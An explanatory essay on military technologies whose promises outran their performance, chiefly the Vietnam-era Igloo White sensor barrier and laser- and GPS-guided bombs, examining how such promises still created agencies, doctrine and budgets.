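# How oversold military technologies changed institutions despite missing their promises

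## What "oversold" means and how a shortfall can still change an institution

A military technology is oversold if its performance or results fall well short of what its backers promised, by the date or under the conditions they named. Armed forces have paid for many such technologies, and plenty of them had little lasting effect. But a few led to a new agency, a rewritten field manual, or a position that diplomats defended in treaty talks for decades. This is puzzling, because one would expect institutions to reorganize around things that work.

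Four American cases show the pattern. The first is the electronic battlefield of the Vietnam War. From the end of 1967 until 1973, American aircraft dropped acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the web of roads through Laos that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the south. Computers in Thailand turned the signals into targets for bombers. In a speech in October 1969, General William Westmoreland presented such a system as the future of land warfare. Precision strike, the second case, means hitting a chosen target from a distance with guided munitions, which are bombs, shells or missiles that correct their course after release. American pilots used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam from 1968. Planners in the 1970s and 1980s hoped to stop a Soviet tank offensive with the successors to these bombs, and the Gulf War of 1991 made guided munitions famous.

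Network-centric warfare is a theory rather than a weapon. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka published it in 1998, arguing that forces linked by data networks would share one picture of the battle, act faster and so fight better. The Pentagon adopted it as a guiding idea for reform in the early 2000s. Missile defense is the oldest of the four, since the Army was working on a nuclear-armed interceptor in the late 1950s. Its best-known promise came in March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan spoke of making nuclear weapons obsolete. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was the research program that followed, and a successor agency still runs American missile defense.

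### Two claims inside one promise

A promise is a public claim, made on a known date, about what a technology will do and what will follow from it. The capability claim is about performance, for example that the bomb will hit the bridge or the interceptor will stop the missile. The consequence claim is about results, for example that the war will be short or the enemy will give up.

A military technology can perform as claimed without delivering the expected outcome, as happened in Iraq. In 1993 Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney wrote that American forces needed a technological edge "to win quickly and with minimum casualties". Ten years later precise weapons, good surveillance and fast communications helped break Iraq's regular army and the Republican Guard in about three weeks, which supported the claim about capability. But an insurgency followed, and American troops stayed until 2011.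 *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, treats the episode as evidence that superior battlefield technology has limits when the objectives are political.

Scholars of civilian technology make a similar distinction, with one more category. Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, analyzed public statements about new medical devices and found that each made claims about how the device works, how people will adopt it, and what problem it will solve. In one of their examples, a chip for testing male fertility at home, the claims are that the chip counts sperm cells, that men will use it in private, and that insurers will save money. Any of the three can be false while the others are true.

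A military that takes up a technology, trains with it and builds units around it has changed as an institution, even if the device does not work as described or does not solve the problem. The adoption claim can therefore be correct even when the capability and consequence claims are both wrong.

### Three tests

Almost any weapon disappoints somebody, so the word "oversold" needs some discipline. A technology counts as both oversold and institutionally important if it passes three tests:

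1. Someone with authority made a public promise about it, on a known date.
2. Records show that performance or results fell well short of that promise.
3. A lasting change in an institution can be traced to the technology, or to belief in it.

Whether a promise failed depends partly on its wording. In 1966 Secretary of the Army Stanley Resor said of Nike-X, a planned defense against nuclear missiles, that "all major engineering problems have been solved", a flat claim that can be checked against the historical record. Sheila Widnall, Secretary of the Air Force in the 1990s, was more careful about the airborne laser, a weapon carried in a Boeing 747. She said it was possible that the laser was in the same league as the atomic bomb, the satellite, the jet engine, stealth and the microchip. Critics often quote remarks like hers as failed predictions, but a statement that something is possible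 is not proved false when the thing does not happen.

Evidence of a shortfall has to come from tests, audits or combat, measured against the conditions in the promise. Nike-X led to Safeguard, which opened its only operational site in North Dakota in 1975. The site closed within months because of its cost and doubts that it could cope with a large attack. Records this clear are fairly uncommon. *New Precision Strike Weapons in the Russo-Ukrainian War* says that predictions about emerging weapons are "rarely held to account" once the weapons reach a battlefield.

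Requiring a lasting change excludes ordinary failed purchases. The Navy's rail gun, which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force, easily meets the first two requirements. Naval officials and contractors called it revolutionary, but its barrels wore out, it fired slowly, and ships could not supply enough power. When the Navy cancelled the program in 2021, after spending about $500 million over fifteen years, it still fought much as it had before.

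A technology that succeeds late is a different case. The British massed tanks at Cambrai in 1917, but years passed before tanks were reliable enough to lead a rapid advance. Armies' eventual reorganization around tanks is easy to explain, because by then the tanks worked. But nobody can recognize a late success in advance. In *High-Energy Laser Weapons*, Rossiter (2019) accused laser advocates of overpromising readiness, and that charge could be entirely fair even if lasers become common weapons later. Calling a technology "oversold" means judging a promise as of its date, without ruling out that the technology will eventually work.

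A technology can be oversold deliberately or by honest mistake. Nikita Khrushchev deliberately deceived people when he boasted about Soviet missile production in the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. An engineer who sincerely but wrongly expects a sensor to work in the jungle has also oversold it. In practice there is no sharp line between deception and honest error, and the tests leave motive out because documents seldom settle it.

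The concept closest to overselling is hype, which *Hyping emerging military technology* (2023) defines as excessive expectations about a technology's near-term impact. The paper adds that scholars have made little attempt to study what hype does to military innovation. The "hype cycle" describes a curve of attention in which enthusiasm climbs, collapses and perhaps recovers. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the collapse as the point at which expectations lose their power to drive and coordinate people. In the cases that matter here, the office that the enthusiasm created still has a staff and a budget after the collapse.

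### What counts as institutional change

Doctrine is a military force's official account of how it intends to fight, used in training and planning. A change in doctrine shows up in revised manuals, in what staff colleges teach and in what units rehearse on exercise. A general's speech is weak evidence of such a change, because officers may go on training as before.

A budget change is a lasting shift in where the money goes. The best evidence is a line of spending that continues for years, through changes of administration and after bad test results. Such a shift can happen without proof that the technology works. William Perry, who oversaw Pentagon research in the late 1970s and became Secretary of Defense in 1994, described a shift that came well before any such proof. By his account, the Carter administration held the size of the forces steady, cut purchases and readiness, and protected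 research and development, betting that larger budgets would later pay for turning the research into equipment. Perry thought the bet had succeeded.

New organizations are easier to observe because an agency has a founding order, a staff and legal powers. An alliance change is a lasting change in what allies have committed to do for one another. Signed agreements, shared funding, and bases and crews abroad are evidence of it, but friendly language in a summit communiqué proves little. For treaties, the evidence is the text itself, a notice of withdrawal, or a negotiating record in which one side refuses to give up a weapon.

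Finding that an institution changed does not establish the cause, which may be a technology's capability or its promise. Capability-driven change comes from the part of the technology that works. An air force that plans fewer sorties per target because its bombs now hit is responding to a capability, even if the bombs fall short of their advertised performance. Promise-driven change comes from believing a promise or from hedging against it, which means taking costly precautions against a weapon that may never work.

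The Dutch Army's robotics unit is a small present-day example. Utrecht University's *That really appeals to me* describes research on the unit by Sofie van der Maarel and colleagues. The ambition to be a technologically advanced force had led to policies, budgets and the unit itself, but the unit's daily work did not match the large expectations around it. *Quantum Technology Hype and National Security* reports something similar on a larger scale, with ample hype about quantum computers, communications and sensors, and consequential decisions that appear to follow from it, though those decisions may have had other causes.

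Timing is the most useful clue to what caused a reorganization. If the reorganization came before the technology worked, working technology cannot have caused it, although a promising early test might have. What officials wrote at the time also helps, but a fashionable technology can be a convenient excuse for a reform somebody already wanted. Theories of military innovation differ on how often that happens. Most large changes rested partly on technology that worked and partly on unmet promises, so it helps to ask what the working part alone would have justified.

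### Marshall's revolution in military affairs

The most influential account of how new technology changes armed forces came from Andrew Marshall, who for four decades directed the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compared American military strength with that of rivals. He took the idea from Soviet writers, who worried in the 1980s about what they called a reconnaissance-strike complex, which linked sensors, command systems and long-range guided weapons. Soviet plans for a war in Europe relied on superior numbers and successive waves of attacking troops, and a system that could find and destroy the later waves far behind the front would undercut both.

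Marshall's office turned this into a general theory. Krepinevich, then an Army lieutenant colonel, wrote in its assessment that such a revolution occurs when new technologies in military systems combine with new operational concepts (ideas of how to use the equipment in a campaign) and organizational changes to fundamentally alter the character of war. *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (Daniels, 2022) quotes Marshall's view that "the revolution itself takes place only when new concepts of operation develop", often together with new organizations. German armored warfare is the usual example. The Germans separated their tanks from foot soldiers and planned operations around speed.

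The airborne laser shows how a working device can fail for lack of an operational concept. In February 2010 it destroyed a ballistic missile in flight. To use it in war, however, the Air Force would have needed a fleet of 747s circling slowly inside enemy airspace, waiting for a launch. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates thought that absurd, and the program ended in 2011. *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* lists a viable system with no operational concept among the ways military revolutions fail. It also lists a concept that military culture will not accept and a new force structure that demands too large a change in existing organizations.

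Marshall was more tentative than many of his followers. In a May 1994 memorandum, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), he called the coming revolution "a hypothesis or conjecture" and placed it over the next 20 to 30 years. He asked for 10 to 20 years of experiments with new concepts and organizations, and was prepared to shrink the forces to pay for them. Daniels argues that after the Gulf War, people outside Marshall's office mistook precision strike for *the* revolution, when the theory treated it as one in a historical series of revolutions. In 2002 Marshall still wrote that the United States had "not fully exploited and adjusted to" information technology.

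Not everyone accepted that military change comes in revolutions. The Dupuy Institute's *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions* (2025) reposted an earlier Marshall memorandum with the comment that the post's own writer had always believed in an evolution in military affairs. The post doesn't argue for this view, but it points to a weakness in the theory, which gives no measure of how much change makes a revolution. Historians have never agreed on a list of them.

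Marshall's theory explains how new capabilities change institutions, but it also gives militaries a respectable reason to change in response to a promise. If the revolution depends on new organizations, a military that waits for the technology to prove itself will reorganize too late. Anyone who accepts the theory therefore has a reason to reorganize early, based on what the technology is expected to do, which is awkward when the technology is oversold.

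### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists have studied how expectations have these effects, mostly outside the military, in a field called the sociology of expectations. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, start from the observation that many technical ventures need momentum before anyone has shown they are useful, and that promises supply it. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, made the stronger claim that promises become requirements, and he developed the idea further with Arie Rip. One of his cases was the worldwide race for high-definition television.

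In rough outline, someone makes a broad promise that attracts interest. Funders and users ask what the technology would have to do, which turns the promise into a list of functions. The list justifies a project with its own money and some protection from critics, called a "protected space" in the field. When results come in, the promoters restate the promise and the cycle begins again. Borup and Konrad note that repeating the cycle may narrow the gap between the promise and the technical work, but does not always do so.

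Suppose a chief of staff announces that sensors will track every enemy vehicle within ten years. A planning office writes a requirement for the sensors' range and reliability. Designers of the next aircraft must leave room for a receiver, the artillery school drafts a course, and a rival service starts its own sensor program to avoid losing the mission. These people can all do this without believing the announcement, as long as they expect the others to act on it. By the time a field test goes badly, several budgets and careers depend on the requirement, and dropping it would mean undoing all of them.

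*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a journal editorial, sets out the field's approach. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarizes its view as holding that promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make success more likely. This is plausible for television, where a common standard works partly because everyone adopts it, but it applies only partly to weapons. Money and talent can improve a radar, but an enemy has good reason to make it fail, and believing in an interceptor does not make it more accurate. Even when a weapon falls short, its promise can still lead a military to write a requirement, set up an office and start a training course.

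### Why budgets inflate promises

Programs compete for money before anyone can test what they offer. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes excessive optimism to rivalry between the services, "strategic misrepresentation" by program managers seeking resources, and honest errors such as underestimating how long a project will take. Even if ten managers make sincere guesses, the one who wins the money with the most impressive guess will usually have guessed too high.

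Private capital is a newer source of pressure to oversell. Tech Policy Press' *Tech Venture Capital and the Hype of War* points out that investors in defense start-ups want to see progress within 18 to 24 months, but military purchasing is much slower, so the companies exaggerate.

Claims about a technology's consequences are the easiest to inflate under these conditions. Testers can see an interceptor miss its target on a range, but they cannot show before a war that a network of sensors will fail to shorten it.

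## The electronic battlefield: activity measured in place of success

An air force bombs a supply road to cause a shortage of ammunition at the far end. It can count the trucks it hits, but it can't measure the shortage from the air. Evaluators of public programs call a number like trucks hit an output, because it records what the program does. The shortage would be an outcome, the change the program exists to produce. Officials who have to show progress tend to report outputs, which accumulate nightly and are easy to chart. The sensor barrier that American forces planned in 1966 and ran in Laos until the end of the war produced enormous outputs, but its outcome is still hard to identify.

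### A barrier in place of the bombing

By January 1966 American aircraft had been bombing North Vietnam for most of a year, but supplies still moved south. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon, suggested a line of mines and barbed wire across Vietnam and Laos instead. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara liked the idea and put it to the Jasons, a group of university scientists who took on short defense projects through the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization. According to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history of the campaign, McNamara had already decided to test the concept and research was under way by the time the Jasons' reports reached him.

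The Jasons concluded that the bombing had not measurably weakened North Vietnam's war in the South. They recommended one barrier against soldiers on foot, just below the demilitarized zone between the two Vietnams, and another against trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), they thought the barriers could be built from parts that existed or nearly existed, perhaps within about a year of approval. They were too hopeful about the engineering but much more careful about the enemy. Nalty records their warnings that results would be slow to appear and that the North Vietnamese might trick the sensors, sweep the mines, bring up antiaircraft guns or find new routes. The Jasons estimated the cost at perhaps $800 million, excluding aircraft.

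McNamara told President Johnson that October that the plan would cost about $1 billion. Senior commanders disliked it, and the Joint Chiefs objected that clearing and holding the ground would take six or seven divisions. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, thought the plan "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical".

All this was secret, so none of it counts as a promise. The public heard of the project on September 7, 1967, when McNamara announced an electronic barrier south of the demilitarized zone. Reporters soon called it the McNamara Line. North Vietnamese artillery disrupted the construction, which stopped early in 1968 with four strongpoints instead of a continuous line. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird cancelled the project in March 1969, saying, "It did not work out as expected." The part in Laos went ahead under a series of code names, of which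 Igloo White is the best remembered.

General Westmoreland, who had considered the barrier theoretical, made a bolder promise in October 1969, when he was Chief of Staff of the Army. In *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he told an audience of the Army's supporters that sensors, data links and computers would find and track enemy forces almost instantly, with the chance of a first-round kill "approaching certainty". He said commanders would need fewer troops to pin an enemy down, and that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield". The Texas Observer (1969) repeated the 10-year prediction to its subscribers for the Thanksgiving season.

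Westmoreland said in the speech that the ten-year timeline depended on "cooperative effort" from industry and science, and he still saw a need for mobile troops and skilled soldiers. He also anticipated the objection that infantry were doing most of the fighting in Vietnam. He replied that a few visionaries had seen the future of armored warfare in the clumsy British tanks at Cambrai in 1917, and that the sensors in Vietnam offered similar evidence. This is a fair argument for continuing to experiment, but it doesn't support any particular deadline, and there was still no automated battlefield in October 1979.

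### From a sensor to a bomb

Colonel Jesse Gatlin, who visited the control center in March 1968, left the best account of how the system worked day to day. His report, *Igloo White (Initial Phase)* (Gatlin, 1968), which the Air Force later declassified, begins with how officers chose a road. They studied photographs and intelligence reports, picked a stretch, and asked the American embassy in Laos for permission to put sensors there. The embassy usually answered in three or four days.

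Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of four to eight. The acoustic type, adapted from the buoys the Navy used to listen for submarines, hung in the trees from a camouflaged parachute. The seismic type fell through the branches and buried its nose in the soil, where it detected vibration from passing vehicles. Where the planners expected men on foot, aircraft also scattered tiny explosives, in effect firecrackers, that would pop when stepped on and give the microphones a sound to pick up.

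The sensors' radios were too weak to reach the control center in Thailand. Converted airliners called EC-121s circled near the trail in eight-hour shifts to relay the signals to Nakhon Phanom, an air base close to the Laotian border. A unit of about 400 people there, named Task Force Alpha, ran the Infiltration Surveillance Center, whose two IBM computers matched each signal to a sensor's position on the map. Every five minutes a messenger gave each target assessment officer, usually a lieutenant, a new printout.

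The officer's job was to find a truck convoy in columns of numbers. He divided the distance between two sensors by the time between their first signals to get the convoy's speed, and he estimated the number of trucks from the length of the signals. In Gatlin's example, the officer arrived at five trucks moving north at 17 kilometers an hour. He would get that speed if, for instance, the sensors stood 850 meters apart and the second went off three minutes after the first. If open ground suitable for an attack lay 4.25 kilometers farther on, the trucks would reach it in fifteen minutes.

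Small errors in plotting the sensors could make this calculation badly wrong. Navy patrol planes, which dropped many of the early sensors, missed the intended spot by averages of 262 to 715 meters along the line of flight. Crews photographed each drop so that analysts could plot where the sensor had landed, but the photographs weren't always enough to determine the location. If the officer in the example had the sensor spacing wrong by 250 meters either way, the trucks' true speed could be anywhere from 12 to 22 kilometers an hour, and they could take anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes to arrive.

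He then sent his estimate to a command aircraft. Its controllers could ask a forward air controller (a pilot who searches for targets and directs attacks on them) to look. They could also send bombers or give other tasks priority. When a strike followed, the crew usually could not see the trucks. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that the sensors only showed the zone in which the trucks were moving, so the Air Force used weapons that spread their effect across the zone.

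Major General Alton Slay ran operations for the Seventh Air Force, the command responsible for the bombing. He later said he doubted anyone could prove that the version crews used at night had destroyed a single truck.

### False alarms and missing roads

Gunfire, thunder and animals, especially frogs, set off the sensors. Some sensors went off for no reason anyone could find, while others sank too far into soft ground to work properly. By late March 1968, aircraft had dropped 886 sensors in the area of Laos where the system was used to detect trucks, and 177 were still transmitting. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* reports that, over the whole campaign, 80 percent of more than 20,000 sensors worked after the drop. The two figures are compatible because the museum's percentage describes sensors that had just landed, and their batteries ran down within weeks.

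The center sent out 3,964 reports of possible truck targets between December 1967 and March 24, 1968. Air controllers confirmed 446 of them, about one in nine, and aircraft attacked 370. In January 1968, 1,114 reports went unconfirmed, 374 of them because a controller made no visual contact. Most of the rest were never properly checked, because of bad weather, a shortage of controllers, or strikes already in progress nearby, so the low confirmation rate does not show that the other reports were false. Pilots could see more trucks on the roads than they had time to attack, so they had little reason to follow up a lieutenant's estimate. Gatlin called the system "almost redundant" under those conditions.

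The analysts seldom learned whether they had been right, and the false alarms made them reluctant to declare targets at all. Their superiors responded by renaming false alarms. When an investigator asked Major Jerry Hudson about them at closed Senate hearings in November 1970, Hudson replied that the term was no longer in use and had been replaced by "non targetable activation". The exchange appears in a hostile article in the Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), a student newspaper.

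The North Vietnamese did much of what the Jasons had predicted. They destroyed sensors, drove animals past them, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool devices that detected people by smell. Nalty adds that playing a recording of truck engines might deceive an acoustic sensor, and that soldiers could clear a minefield by throwing rocks or dragging branches across the trip wires. Drivers also learned that daytime aircraft tended to leave late in the afternoon, when the ground crews changed shifts, and they ran their convoys before the night patrols arrived.

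A more basic weakness was that even reliable sensors could monitor only known roads. The network of roads and trails may eventually have reached 12,000 miles, much of it under trees or a woven canopy of branches. Even at the height of the bombing, work crews were adding a mile or two of new road a day.

### The truck count

The goals that officials set for the system encouraged counting. McNamara had asked for a threefold increase in damage to enemy resources, which is a goal for output. In December 1967, the system's first month, aircraft destroyed 8.7 times as many trucks as in December 1966. After adjusting for heavier traffic, Air Force analysts put the improvement at 3.8 times, still above the goal. They gave the sensors only part of the credit, because crews also had better night-vision scopes and tactics, more air controllers were available, and the enemy was sending more trucks.

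Gatlin thought it would be a mistake to judge the system by truck kills, partly because a pilot and a sensor often found the same truck. The Seventh Air Force kept publishing truck-kill totals, claiming 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that these totals don't separate trucks found by sensors from the rest. The AC-130 gunship, the most effective aircraft against trucks, had its own detection equipment and mostly found its own targets.

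Few people in Washington believed the last figure, 20,000 trucks. In April 1971 the staff of a Senate foreign relations subcommittee wrote that most American officials, including Air Force officers, discounted the claims by about 30 percent, which would leave 14,000. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted them by 75 percent, which would leave 5,000. The larger discount was arbitrary, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but the CIA also had agents in the enemy's ranks whose reports contradicted the claims. The Senate staff objected that 20,000 was more trucks than the American embassy thought there were in all of North Vietnam.

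Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later partly defended the Air Force's truck claims. He found that the number of trucks it claimed roughly matched the number North Vietnam imported. He thought this removed the most obvious reason for dismissing the claims, though it did not prove them right.

The import figures in Nalty support Mark's account for the early years but cast doubt on it for later ones. North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970, or fewer than 18,000 in total, and the Air Force claimed 16,000 in the first two dry seasons. But it claimed 20,000 for 1970–71 alone, more than North Vietnam had acquired in those three years. Hanoi ordered many more trucks in 1971, but Nalty thinks it was more likely stocking up for the 1972 offensive than replacing losses.

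The category "destroyed or damaged" adds to the uncertainty, since mechanics can repair a damaged truck and pilots can then hit it again. The true number seems more likely to lie between the two discounted figures than to match the full claim, but nobody has the records to be more precise. Air commanders and intelligence agencies had a similar dispute over Iraqi tank losses during the 1991 Gulf War.

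### What reached the South

Even an accurate truck count would not show whether the campaign succeeded. Thomas Thayer, who ran a Pentagon office that analyzed the war, estimated that only about 5 of every 100 tons of cargo entering North Vietnam started down the trail, and that more than two-thirds of this reached the battlefield.

Even with a loss of up to a third, Hanoi could have delivered 5 tons by sending 7.5, and kept 92.5 for other purposes. Making up the losses would have required extra trucks, fuel and drivers, and many people died on the trail, but Hanoi had enough in reserve to keep delivering. Thayer concluded that the bombing probably put a ceiling on what the North could do in the South, and that the ceiling was "pretty high".

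North Vietnamese commanders could also control how many supplies they needed, because they could break off the fighting and wait when supplies ran low. Nalty argues that bombing a supply line could succeed only if ground combat forced the enemy to use supplies faster than he could replace them, and that the North Vietnamese were free to avoid such combat for most of these years.

In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. Some of the force came straight across the demilitarized zone, but other tanks had driven down the trail through Laos, and the sensors had missed them. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, asked his analysts how this had happened. One of them, C. V. Sturdevant, answered that much of the equipment had probably travelled partly on roads the Americans didn't know about. He thought his colleagues had wrongly assumed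 that the sensors covered the whole network, and that the sensors themselves had not failed.

This makes a low reading hard to interpret. The sensors recorded a large drop in truck traffic after January 1972, two months before the invasion. An analyst who had only the sensor activations could not tell whether the bombing was working, or whether the supplies were already in place or moving on a road without sensors.

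Nalty judges that the campaign did no more than inconvenience the enemy. George Keegan, an intelligence chief for the Seventh Air Force in 1968 and 1969, said that he and his colleagues had never expected much from it and that it had worked about as well as they expected. The barrier looks better than the bombing it was meant to replace, because the United States lost fewer aircraft and fewer American lives in the Laos campaign, though neither made Hanoi give up.

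### Did it cost $1 billion a year?

Accounts of Igloo White often put its cost at $1 billion a year, but most figures from the time are totals. McNamara's $1 billion was an estimate for the entire barrier, and someone may later have mistaken it for an annual cost. In 1970 Senator William Proxmire said that the electronic battlefield had cost over $2 billion, while Senator John Stennis, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, put it at $1.685 billion. A Senate subcommittee then found that Congress had appropriated $3.25 billion, some of it still unspent. Spread over the roughly four years since the project began, these sums come to between $400 million and $800 million a year.

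The figures also cover more than the trail, since the program included sensors for troops in South Vietnam. Adding the fuel, bombs and aircraft for the strikes might push the total past $1 billion a year, but that would be the cost of an air campaign, not of the sensor system. Nalty writes of "billions of dollars" over almost five years, which is too vague to confirm the popular figure or rule it out. The program had no separate budget line, and the Oregon Daily Emerald joked that it could never overrun its costs because nobody had published an estimate.

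### What the armed forces kept

The first institutional change came before the technology. In September 1966 McNamara set up an office under Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird to develop the barrier, with the deliberately dull name Defense Communications Planning Group. In January 1967 the White House gave the project the highest national priority. One member joked that the office could have demanded 10,000 chocolate cream pies from the Army by noon the next day and received them without questions. More than a year later, Gatlin found that no type of sensor met its specifications in the field. The office is therefore a clear case of institutional change driven by a promise, though a wartime task force is not in itself a lasting change.

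When North Vietnamese troops surrounded the Marine base at Khe Sanh in January 1968, the Air Force diverted sensors to the nearby hills, a use the planners had not intended. By late March the center had passed 2,377 possible targets to the Marines. Controllers reported strikes on 471, and the Marines confirmed that they had shelled 136 of the positions. These figures again measure activity rather than success, and much besides sensors helped to save the base. But the Marines, who had resented the barrier, said the sensors were useful, and armies could reasonably want to keep this partial capability. Conditions suited the equipment far better at Khe Sanh than on the trail, because the area was small, the defenders knew the ground, and their guns were already within range.

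The Army based its next steps on both the capability and the promise. In his October 1969 speech, Westmoreland announced that a general would coordinate all the Army's work on surveillance and sensors, and that a facility at Fort Hood, Texas, would test new equipment and new kinds of unit. He named the officers who would run them, so his own words document the link between these posts and the automated battlefield. The Army's later Operational Test Command traces its history to the Fort Hood facility, which is probably the most durable result of the episode and has long outlived the idea of reaching an automated battlefield by 1979.

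The evidence for other uses is thinner. South Vietnam never took over the network in Laos, but its divisions did receive sensor units, according to the Oregon Daily Emerald. The newspaper also reported that officers told the Senate the Border Patrol already had thermal devices for spotting people who crossed the border. This testimony shows that officials presented border surveillance as a use for the same family of equipment, but not that the trail sensors led to later border systems.

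Igloo White resembled the way American forces now fight, and its admirers claim that it foreshadowed current practice. Remote sensors fed a distant computer center, which sent aircraft against targets that the crews often couldn't see. Planners returned to a similar arrangement in the late 1970s with Assault Breaker, a project to find and destroy Soviet tanks far behind the front. But engineers who face the same problem can reach the same design independently, so proving that later programs descended from Igloo White would require records showing that people, equipment or lessons passed from one program to the next. Nalty thought another center like the one at Nakhon Phanom was out of the question, and expected simpler monitoring, like that used at Khe Sanh, to survive.

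Gatlin asked in 1968 whether drones might take over from the EC-121 relay aircraft, and the Air Force did replace the EC-121s with a small propeller plane that could fly without a crew. Every operational flight had a pilot on board, though, so the plane's resemblance to today's surveillance drones is misleading.

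## Precision strike: capability that arrived late and in part

In May 1968, American crews began dropping laser-guided bombs on the southern end of North Vietnam. One aircraft released the bomb, a second held a laser beam on the target, and the bomb steered toward the reflected light. More than half of the first 76 scored direct hits (Watts, 2007, *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*), an unusually good result for a weapon in its first months of combat.

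Precision strike is the hardest of the four cases to call oversold, because the claims about accuracy largely came true in the end. Guided bombs are a partial capability, meaning their performance is real and useful but narrower, later or less reliable than promised. Laser guidance needs clear air, the Air Force took two decades to start planning its campaigns around it, and the slogan "one target, one bomb" was an exaggeration.

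The claims about consequences proved much less accurate. In his history dissertation, *Precision Guided Munitions*, the Air Force officer Gillespie (2002) summed up the new American way of war as "quick decisive victories with minimum casualties". He finished it a few months after guided bombs had helped to drive the Taliban from power in Afghanistan within weeks. American troops stayed there until 2021, when the Taliban returned to power.

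### Laser and satellite guidance

A laser-guided bomb is an ordinary bomb with a guidance kit attached. Someone in an aircraft or on the ground points a pulsed laser at the target, and some of the light scatters back upward. A detector in the bomb's nose, divided into quadrants, registers which side the light is coming from, and the fins move to bring the bomb back into line. The laser has to stay on the target until impact, which took about 30 seconds in the early attacks. Cloud, smoke or dust can block the light at any point during that time.

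The best-known satellite-guided bomb, the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), is an ordinary bomb fitted with a guidance kit. Satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcast their positions and the exact time. A receiver in the bomb's tail works out where it is from how long the signals from several satellites took to arrive. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, track the bomb's movement between GPS updates. The crew loads coordinates, and the bomb steers to them through cloud or darkness without detecting the target.

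B-2 bombers first used the JDAM in combat in 1999, when they dropped 652 of the 2,000-pound version on Serbia. In testing, half the bombs had landed within 9.6 meters of the aim point. Weapons very rarely do better in war than in testing, but Watts reports that this distance shrank to about 4 meters in combat because the B-2's radar corrected errors in the coordinates on the way in.

### What accuracy is worth

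That distance is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the weapons land. If the misses scatter evenly in every direction, following the usual bell curve, the chance that one bomb lands within a distance R of the aim point is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance of a miss is one half, which matches the definition of CEP. When R is twice the CEP, the exponent is 4 and the chance of a miss falls to about 6 percent.

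If a target has a radius of 10 meters and the bombs have a CEP of 60 meters, (R/CEP)² is (1/6)², or about 0.028, and P, the chance that one bomb hits, is about 2 percent. The chance that n bombs all miss is (1 − P)^n, so a 90 percent chance of at least one hit takes about 120 bombs. With a CEP of 3 meters, P is above 99.9 percent, and one bomb is enough.

The real improvement in Vietnam was larger. F-105 pilots who dive-bombed heavily defended targets by eye had a CEP of 500 feet, or about 152 meters, and by the same formula they would have needed about 770 bombs. Because unguided bombing was so inaccurate, planners before guided weapons counted on using large numbers of bombs. In 1939 the Army Air Corps drew up charts that showed commanders how many they had to drop to be reasonably sure of one hit.

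The formula leaves out some causes of failure, such as a bomb failing to guide. In 1969 this happened to about 15 percent of the laser-guided bombs dropped in Southeast Asia, which limited a single bomb's chance of success to about 85 percent, however small the CEP. A second bomb raised the limit to almost 98 percent, so sending two was often sensible even when one would probably have been enough.

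The formula also assumes that the aim point is the target. If the coordinates are 50 meters off, bombs with a CEP of 3 meters will reliably hit the wrong place. On May 7, 1999, satellite-guided bombs dropped by a B-2 worked as designed and hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American intelligence had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. A precise weapon aimed at the wrong place won't hit the target by luck, as an inaccurate one might, so it depends wholly on what its users know about the target, which CEP does not measure.

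### Twenty years on the shelf

Guided weapons had been used in combat long before 1968. Watts, who flew F-4 fighters in Vietnam and later worked on the Air Force's study of the Gulf War, dates their first successes to 1943. That May, an American patrol plane sank a German submarine with a torpedo that homed in on sound. In September, German bombers sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with two radio-controlled glide bombs.

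Some parts of the armed forces took up guided weapons almost at once, while others resisted for decades. Watts attributes the difference to whether they had an alternative. A submerged submarine can dodge in three dimensions, so a torpedo running straight at a fixed depth has hardly any chance of hitting it, and the Navy's submariners wanted guided torpedoes before the Second World War ended. Tank shells reach their targets in a couple of seconds, too quickly for the targets to move away, so tank crews still rely on guns. Bomber crews were in between, because targets such as bridges stay still and pilots could always hope to hit them with enough ordinary bombs.

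The Thanh Hoa bridge, south of Hanoi, was a severe test of that hope. The United States flew about 870 sorties against it between 1965 and 1968 and lost eleven planes without bringing down a span. On May 13, 1972, fourteen F-4s attacked with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 ordinary ones and knocked the western end off its support. Trains couldn't use the bridge for the rest of the year, though the North Vietnamese soon had trucks crossing again. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) reports that over the whole campaign, the Air Force used nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs in the thirteen months from February 1972, and more than 5,100 were direct hits.

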